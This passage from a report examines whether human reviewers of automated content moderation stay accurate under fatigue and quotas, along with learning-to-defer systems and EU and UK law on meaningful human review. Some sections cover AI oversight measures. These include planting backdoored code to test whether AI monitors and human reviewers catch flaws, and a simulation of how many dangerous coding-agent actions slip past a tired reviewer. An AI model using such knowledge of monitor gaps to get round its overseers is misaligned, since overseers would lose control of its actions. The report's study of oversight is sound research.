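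With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared different screens after a single task, so its published comparison provides little evidence about whether anyone's decisions got worse over time. In interviews, participants described the tool as protection against coming to see biased opinions as normal. That concern suggests that moderators might become more lenient over time. For example, a moderator who reads slurs all day might gradually stop noticing the milder ones. Participants who saw softened comments rated them as less hateful, but they were responding to different wording, so this isn't evidence of growing leniency.

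There is more research on distress. Park and colleagues cite studies linking regular exposure to abusive material with anxiety, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder, and report that the strain can lead moderators to quit. These findings are reasons to protect moderators whether or not their accuracy declines, but they do not show that distressed moderators make more mistakes, or whether such mistakes would mostly be wrong removals or missed violations.

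Reviewers can get faster through practice or because they take less care. Some moderators in the Snapchat experiment were slower before they got used to the posts, so practice apparently explains their gain in speed. The English mammogram experts also sped up without a clear loss of accuracy, so speed alone doesn't show that reviewers are fatigued.

Even when a moderator changes their verdict on the same post, the cause may be ordinary inconsistency rather than fatigue. People who label comments as toxic sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues cite an analysis of one popular labelling task in which a model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers allowed for this inconsistency. On that scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A study of fatigue would need to show that moderators contradict themselves more in the sixth hour of a shift than they would over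 the same interval when rested.

None of these results shows how the accuracy of the same professional moderators changes over a shift, a week or a career. To measure change over a shift, a study would need to present posts in random order and record the share of known violations caught and the share of harmless posts wrongly removed in each hour. A large platform could run such a study. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would take roughly 290 known violations in the first hour and 290 in the last, or about ten per moderator in each of those hours for a team of 29. Taking the same measurements on Monday and Friday mornings could reveal a decline over the week that a night's sleep does not reverse.

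Changes over a career are harder to measure, and they might include a loss of skill unrelated to tiredness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise AI. If the paper is right, performance should decline over months or years, and a holiday would not restore it. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, much of it from outside moderation, and it has no new measurements. Experience might also improve review, as it may on Reddit, where longer-serving moderators tended to reverse the decisions of newer ones.

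Comparing veterans with newcomers would not show whether moderators get worse over time, because the comparison leaves out those who quit. Suppose 100 moderators start together and all catch 75% of violations. Over two years, distress lowers the rate to 65% for 50 of them, who then quit, while the other 50 still catch 75%. The platform would see no decline among its veterans, although the average for the original group had fallen to 70%. To find that decline, it would have to measure each moderator regularly from the first week and include the last results of those who left.

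## How much to send to reviewers, and how to keep them attentive

If reviewers miss more as their caseload grows, a platform that sends them every doubtful post may catch fewer violations than one that sends only some. This depends on how quickly reviewers' performance falls, which is still unclear for professional moderators, and on how well the software chooses which posts to send.

### When more review catches less

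Suppose a reviewer spots every violation in her first 50 cases. After that, her chance of spotting one drops by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%, where it stays (all numbers are invented). If she gets 100 cases with 10 violations spread evenly among them, she catches about 7.6. The table shows what happens if software first clears 40 of the cases, so that she never sees them, or only moves those 40 to the end of her queue.

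| What the software does | Violations among the 40 cases | Violations she catches |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the queue alone | 4 | 7.6 |
| Clears 40 cases, chosen well | 1 | 8.8 |
| Clears 40 cases, chosen at random | 4 | 5.9 |
| Moves 40 cases to the end, chosen well | 1 | 9.3 |

If the software chooses well which 40 of the 100 cases to clear, the reviewer reads the other 60, which contain nine violations. She stays nearly fresh throughout, so she catches more violations than she would by reading all 100, with 40% less work. If the software chooses at random, she is just as fresh but never sees four of the violations. Clearing 40 cases helps only if they contain at most two violations.

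Moving the 40 cases to the end works better still, because she has a 42% chance of catching the one violation among them. Extra cases therefore do harm only if they come before violations. The table doesn't count harmless posts that she wrongly removes when tired, which might mean the last 40 cases aren't worth reading. A platform can reorder a queue of posts, but an AI agent usually needs an answer about one action before it can start the next.

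*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a simulation study by an independent researcher, shows the same curve. Turan hand-labelled 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should not run at all. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 50 cases, the best escalation rate was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 39% got through. With a capacity of ten, 56% got through even at the best setting.

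These figures depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. The simulated reviewer also never makes a mistake when fresh, so real results would probably be worse. One author judged which actions the simulation counts as dangerous, and such judgements differ. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, with one calling 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. How far real reviewers would disagree is still unknown.

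Some evidence from outside the simulation suggests that good sorting saves work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 29.6% of one system's output and 39.2% of the other's, presumably because the second system's confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

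Reviewers who see only what the software flags cannot catch what it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in an American food assistance programme. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by checking flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by combining those checks with ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. A moderation team could likewise set aside some of the time when its reviewers are most alert for posts that the software passed, though few of those will be violations.

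### Systems that learn when to ask a person

A fixed threshold sends a case to a person when the software is unsure. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, also considers whether the person would do any better. Such a system has a classifier and a gate, which gives each case to either the classifier or the person. The most accurate gate follows this rule:

ask the person if P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(software is right on this case)

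If the software has a 70% chance of being right about a post and the reviewer has an 80% chance, the post should go to her. If her chance is only 60%, perhaps because the post is in a dialect she doesn't know, the software should decide even though it is unsure. Most systems that divide posts this way treat a reviewer's accuracy as constant. If hers falls from 80% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon, the same post should go to her in the morning but be decided by the software in the afternoon.

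FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, builds such a decline into the gate. It assumes that accuracy follows a curve with two phases. If n is the number of cases the person has handled in this session, then

warm-up, until n = m: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / m)²

fatigue, after that: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − h)))

Here m is the number of cases she needs to reach her best, h marks the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, she starts at 90%, reaches 100% after five cases, falls to 85% after about 38, and ends near 70%.

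The gate's inputs are each new case and n, which rises by one only when the gate gives the case to the person. Once she has warmed up, every case she takes makes her slightly less accurate on the rest, so the gate has to send her only the cases where she helps most. It learns to do this by trial and error, through reinforcement learning in simulated sessions where it earns a point for each correct final decision.

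FALCON also limits how many cases the person gets. For example, to have the software decide about 40% of cases, the researchers set her share between 55% and 65%. During training, one penalty grows if the gate sends her too many cases, and another if it sends too few.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over different ways of dividing the cases between person and software, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best of four other methods, depending on the collection. When FALCON was trained on one fatigue pattern at a time with everyday objects, its lead was 0.8 points if the person hardly tired, 3.8 under normal fatigue and 5.0 if the person's accuracy collapsed quickly. When the person hardly tired, dividing the cases brought no gain over leaving them all to the person or all to the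 software.

These tests used only simulated people, who tired equally from easy and hard cases, did not recover during a session and made mistakes at random. The only check against real behaviour used the old mammogram curve, which is steeper than the English screening data suggest. If moderators resemble the English experts, FALCON would take cases away from people who could still judge them well.

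A platform can't just use a performance curve from another field, because even radiologists do not all change in the same way. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy images they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The English experts, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

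Mou and colleagues' gate keeps a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, instead of assuming a curve. The record includes only her answers to cases the gate sent her, and only once someone has checked them.

One test used real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 everyday images. When the researchers replayed these answers in their original order, the new gate made the person and software together 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than a gate that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each person's accuracy tended to decline. In the simulated version of the test, hiding the person's results from the gate lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although the results mattered more when her accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A gate that works without those results would help on a platform, where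 it may take weeks to find out that a decision was wrong.

Mou and colleagues also tried the method on hate speech, using 24,783 tweets in runs of ten. They again simulated the experts. One declined steadily, one warmed up and then tired, and one improved with practice. The gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points. However, the researchers made each expert's accuracy cross the classifier's, which guaranteed that switching between them could help. A run of ten tweets is also far shorter than a reviewer's shift.

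A gate that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer gets no data on whether she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that shifting decisions to the software as she tires reduces human oversight when the software is also wrong. FALCON and the newer system can only choose between the reviewer and the software, but for many posts a platform would do better to leave the case for a rested reviewer.

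### Test items with known answers

A platform needs to mix test items into the review queue to measure how many violations its reviewers miss, and so whether any of these measures work. Airport security does this because real weapons are too rare to measure how well screeners spot them. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she spotted it. The inserted images also make weapons a more common sight, which should help if people miss them because they are rare.

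American medical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper proposes that AI companies do something similar by planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a piece of code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

A platform that plants a test violation directly in a reviewer's queue measures only whether she catches it. If the platform enters the violation as an ordinary post instead, it also measures whether the software sends it to her. If the software sends her 90% of violations and she catches 80% of those, the first test gives her score of 80%, and the second gives the 72% that she and the software catch together.

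Everyone does well on easy items. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks, yet whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These cases show that passing an attention check doesn't guarantee steady work, but not how common such declines are, because the researchers selected these people for their decline.

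*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors inserted into ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. Making good ones sometimes meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A moderation team would need items like the Polish post about the curtain, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the code.

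Planted violations cannot show whether reviewers remove harmless posts, since a reviewer who removed everything would get a perfect score. The platform therefore also needs to plant harmless posts with a mistaken recommendation to remove them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that even a balanced set covers only the mistakes its designers thought of. A high score therefore does not show whether reviewers would recognize a slur that appeared last week.

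At Snapchat's 18 seconds per post, planting one violation in every 50 posts gives a reviewer 32 a day, which take less than ten minutes in total. If she catches 24 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%. After ten days at the same level, the range narrows to about 70% to 79%. One day's score is therefore a poor basis for disciplining someone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed items to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. An unneeded break does little harm, so the platform can offer one on weak evidence. When the planted violations are violent, the test also exposes reviewers to more disturbing posts.

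### A second reviewer

In a blind second review, another person judges the same case without seeing the first verdict. Seeing it would influence her much as a recommended label would. If two reviewers each catch 80% of violations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of violations.

In practice, people tend to find the same cases hard. Software and people can also miss the same things, as Anthropic's testers and classifier seemed to. A second opinion may also cause more wrong removals. If each reviewer wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts and either can remove a post alone, together they could remove almost 10%. Sending disagreements to a third person would avoid much of this but take more work.

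Second review is inefficient if fatigue is the only problem. Two reviewers who follow the invented curve and read the same 100 cases in the same order catch about 8.5 of the ten violations between them, because both are tired when the last ones arrive. They catch all ten if one of them starts from the end, but also if each reads a different 50 cases, which is half the work. A second review is most useful for catching the mistakes that real reviewers make even when fresh. Mitchell and colleagues suggest it for consequential actions, which in moderation might mean disabling an account or reporting a threat to the police.

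### Fewer decisions, more breaks and lower quotas

Reviewers can also get through a queue with fewer decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. For example, a moderation tool could show 40 copies of the same scam as one case. Grouping fits the finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though that gap has other possible explanations. It also makes each mistake affect more posts, since one wrong click would remove all 40.

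Breaks have better support than most of these remedies. Mou and colleagues drew on a study of radiology residents for their chest X-ray test. The residents' performance declined over each working day and partly recovered after a midday break, though the recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. If the reviewer with the invented curve takes a break after 50 cases and returns only as fresh as she was after 25, she still catches about 9.4 of the ten violations, compared with 7.6 without the break.

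It is less clear what people should do during a break. Park and colleagues cite one study in which pleasant videos, such as landscapes and baby animals, reduced negative feelings among people labelling footage of car accidents. Another study found no benefit from cute or relaxing images for people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

Rotating reviewers between kinds of work should help most if the cause of their fatigue is habituation or distress, because a reviewer who goes from violent videos to spam sees something new and less upsetting. It would do less for someone who has slept badly, and it may take reviewers away from material they know well. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating between work with and without AI assistance. That would maintain reviewers' skill at judging alone and give the platform human labels that the AI's suggestions had not influenced. Their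 paper doesn't test these measures.

Quotas can undo the benefit of the other measures. If an employer raises the daily target from 1,600 posts to 2,000, a reviewer has 14.4 seconds for each instead of 18, and the easiest way to save time is to accept the recommended label. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume over scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. This one case doesn't prove that the workload caused the mistake, but it shows how far a workload can exceed the norm.

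### Softening hate speech

Another idea is to make each case less draining. HateBuffer, Park and colleagues' tool for softening abusive comments, did not measurably reduce its users' fatigue. The 80 participants, 11 of whom had experience moderating online communities, answered a fatigue questionnaire before and after judging 100 comments. Possible scores ranged from −28 to 54.

| Version of the comments | Average rise in fatigue score | Average time for 100 comments | Hate speech removed |
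|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 6.5 | 18.1 minutes | 62% |
| Targets hidden | 4.0 | 18.1 minutes | 54% |
| Offensive phrases rewritten | 5.6 | 26.1 minutes | 67% |
| Both, with a click to see the original | 6.8 | 25.2 minutes | 71% |

The differences in fatigue and in the share of hate speech removed could be due to chance, but the difference in time probably isn't. A moderator with a quota would need around 40% more time to review the same number of posts using rewritten comments, so she might have to work through a break to finish.

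Three-quarters of the participants who were asked still said the rewriting helped protect their mental well-being, so a platform that relied on a satisfaction survey would overrate its effect on fatigue. However, the task lasted less than half an hour on average, and any benefit might take weeks to appear. Results may also differ for images. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which blurring pictures or removing their colour improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate.

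### Comparing review time with approval rate

A platform can also look for signs of fatigue in data it already has. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when cases become more complex. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the software and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are high.

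None of these signs is conclusive, because practice can also make a reviewer faster. An alarm based on speed would also have flagged the English mammogram experts. A sudden change in review time is better treated as a reason to add test items to that reviewer's queue than as proof of carelessness.

Reviewers who work slowly can also miss problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault, so a normal review time would not have revealed their mistake.

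Monitoring also changes the behaviour it measures. A reviewer who knows that short times count against her can leave a post open while she looks away. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Mou and colleagues would allow records of a person's accuracy to be used only to decide who gets the next case. A platform doesn't need individual records to set the length of shifts, because the whole team's hourly results would show when accuracy starts to fall.

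## What the law requires of human review

European law gives users several ways to reach a human reviewer, but it seldom specifies how closely the reviewer has to look. A reviewer who spent three seconds confirming each of the software's decisions would close 9,600 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks, six times as many as a Snapchat moderator at 18 seconds per post. Some laws would accept this as human review, while others would treat her decisions as fully automated.

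### The Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on content moderation is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Under Article 17, a service that restricts a user's content must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a reprint of the text, lists demotion as well as removal among these restrictions, so a platform may not shadow-ban someone without telling her. The main exception is deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

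If Instagram removed an EU user's breast-cancer picture, Meta would have to tell her what it had done, which facts and rule it had relied on, and how she could challenge the decision. It would also have to disclose whether software had found the picture and what part automation had played in the decision. Platforms send these statements to a public database, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the database's fields correspond to Article 17 of the Digital Services Act.

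Article 17 does not require anyone to look at the picture, so a fully automatic removal complies if the platform gives proper reasons. If the three-second reviewer had confirmed a recommended label, Meta would have to disclose the software's part in the decision but not how long she spent on it.

Platforms must involve people once a user complains about a moderation decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and someone who reported a post that the platform left up has the same right. The platform must handle complaints diligently and reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), it must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Meta's rejection of the Al-Shifa Hospital appeal based on a classifier score is the kind of decision that Article 20(6) forbids for users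 in the EU.

"Supervision" in Article 20(6) can be read loosely or strictly. A platform might claim that software can draft every answer as long as qualified staff watch over the process and approve the results in batches. On the stricter reading, a person has to consider each complaint. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, supports the stricter reading because it calls for human review where platforms use automated means. A reviewer who spends three seconds on a complaint might satisfy the article's bare wording, because a qualified person pressed the button. It is much harder to argue that she met the duty of diligence, especially if the user had added context that takes longer to read. But the article sets no minimum review time and no test of whether she read the complaint.

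Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. A national regulator certifies these bodies, which must be independent of the platform and have the necessary expertise. They normally have 90 days to decide. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. A body that merely repeated the platform's verdicts would not be providing the impartial review the article requires, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

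The Act also requires platforms to publish figures about their moderation. Under Article 15, they must report at least once a year on how they use automation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. They must also report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide a complaint. Article 42 requires reports every six months from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must state how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and the moderators' qualifications, training and support. They must also break down the software's accuracy by language, which could show that a model works well in English but badly in Hungarian.

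However, the required error rates cover only the software. Neither article requires a platform to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, so it could employ a thousand people who spend three seconds on each complaint, list them all as qualified staff and comply with both. The median time doesn't show how long reviewers spend on a complaint, since the complaint can wait a week in a queue before someone spends three seconds on it.

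### The AI Act's requirements for human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing inattentive review. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, called automation bias in the article. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the website *EU AI Act human oversight*.

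Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A developer could meet most of its obligations by providing clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, even if the reviewer never used the button. But her employer can hardly claim to have given her the support she needs to override anything if its quota leaves her three seconds per case.

Being aware of automation bias may not help a reviewer much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people had received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera feed, and normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

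Article 14 generally does not apply to ordinary content moderation because it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or machinery, or if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples of areas in Annex III. Deciding whether a picture breaks a platform's nudity rule is not a listed use. The purpose matters more than the technology, so a similar classifier might be high-risk if the police used it to assess evidence.

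Moderators may have more protection here than the users whose posts they judge. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, or that assign tasks based on a worker's individual behaviour. A tool that tracks each moderator's accuracy and sends her fewer cases as she tires could well fall into this category, but the classifier whose decisions she reviews does not.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

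### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection law deals most directly with reviewers who spend three seconds on a decision. A post linked to someone's account is usually personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to moderation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

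Many removals probably don't affect people significantly enough for the legal requirements on human review to apply. In *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of one that does, in which a service automatically removes a video by someone who earns most of her income from her videos. Removing one holiday picture would seldom have such an effect, but banning an account that someone uses to run a shop might.

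Under the same guidance, removing everything above a confidence score is solely automated, but removing content that exactly matches items on a list people have already checked may not be, because people decided beforehand what to do with that material. If Meta's image bank had matched only exact copies of the Colombian cartoon that a reviewer wrongly added to it, every removal might have counted as a human decision, even though no person had considered any of the 215 users who appealed.

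European regulators' joint guidance on Article 22 requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as Green notes. Courts have gone in the same direction. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a lender relied heavily on a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, producing the score was itself an automated decision. A recommended label that reviewers almost always confirm is arguably similar. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human part in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later fine of €825 million against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

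The UK has now written this test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The regulator, the ICO, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

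The ICO applies the test to a recruitment example that closely resembles the three-second reviewer. Software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager's training tells her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though she clicked the button. Her decisions about the green applicants may still count as human. The ICO also does not count the work of people who designed or configured the software as human involvement, because they made no decision about the particular applicant. On that reasoning, an AI company could not call a blocked request a human decision just because its staff had tuned the classifier.

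In the UK, a decision that fails the test can still be legal. Companies may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person affected, let her make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention when she asks for it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A platform whose reviewers spend three seconds on each case can break the law if it omits these safeguards because it believes the reviewers are making the decisions.

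The same Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A reviewer who spends three seconds on each decision has that opportunity, so her decisions would not count as entirely automated.

### How a platform could prove that review is real

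In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to check whether any reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

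This advice is another reason to ask reviewers to explain a sample of their agreements with the system as well as their overrides, since a regulator would question the agreements.

As with the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, a high rate of agreement can't by itself show whether human review is genuine. A platform that feared the regulator could tell its reviewers to override one decision in 20, and they could meet that target with random changes. Review time is better evidence when it is as short as three seconds, but 15 seconds is less conclusive. Results from test items mixed in with real cases would be more convincing than either measure, though none of these laws specifically requires such tests.

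UK guidance may become more precise. The ICO consulted on new draft guidance between March and May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The government can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases.

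### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. According to Green, all of them assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and most of the evidence is against this. He cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

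He also argues that meaningful oversight depends on measures that don't work reliably. Permission to override doesn't help when people override the wrong decisions. Explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is mistaken. People who try to weigh all the evidence still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can make a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, despite its doubts about the tool, because judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

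Oversight can also shift blame onto the person with the least control. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A platform could similarly blame a contractor for a wrongful ban, even if it gave her a poor classifier and only three seconds to correct the classifier's error.

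Green's claim about human ability is stronger than the evidence in this report supports. Staff at the Allegheny hotline caught many wrong scores, as he acknowledges, and the balanced arguments in the German reporting experiment made people much better at resisting wrong advice. How well oversight works seems to depend heavily on time, information and the design of the screen. That is still a problem for rules that require a reviewer but not the conditions the reviewer needs. Green's point about legitimacy doesn't depend on reviewers' ability, because even perfect reviewers could not justify a policy that is unjust when applied correctly.

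### Two replies

Green's own remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory and continue with the professionals who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. How much the algorithm may do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs (the moderation examples below are not Green's):

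| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm (known spam) | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit (quoted slurs) |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit (a new type of scam) | People alone (satire in a language the model handles badly) |

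Platforms can't follow this scheme completely, because people alone could not read everything in the right-hand column. Platforms could still supply the proof, though. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and auditors could test whether reviewers and software together make fewer mistakes than software alone. The platform would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model, because the same reviewer can help with one model and not another. Reviewer A in the earlier example improved on a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time, but made the results worse once the error rate fell to 2%.

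Another reply is that accuracy is the wrong standard for some human decisions. Green cites Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, because a rule fixed in advance cannot respond to a person's circumstances. On this view, someone who has lost her account is entitled to have a person consider her explanation, even if software would have decided slightly more accurately. Green also cites Aziz Huq, who is sceptical of a general right to a human decision. If human reviewers are wrong more often than software, or more biased, that right leads to worse decisions for other users.

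A reviewer who spends three seconds on each case fails on both accounts, because she has not shown that she improves outcomes and has not considered anyone's explanation. The two accounts lead to different results only for a careful reviewer who makes outcomes slightly worse. A platform that required proof of improvement would stop using her, while one that recognised a right to be heard would keep her for users who ask for human review.

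It seems reasonable to demand proof that human review works when a platform presents it as a safeguard against the software's mistakes, and to treat review as a right when a user contests a serious decision. Green objects that many people don't know about or can't use a right that depends on a request, and that the harm has already happened by then. But reviewing decisions only on request keeps the workload manageable. At five minutes each, reading all 165 million appeals that EU users have made to platforms under the Digital Services Act would have taken 13.75 million hours, or the full-time work of about 2,900 people over three years. TikTok alone reported more moderators than that for the EU.
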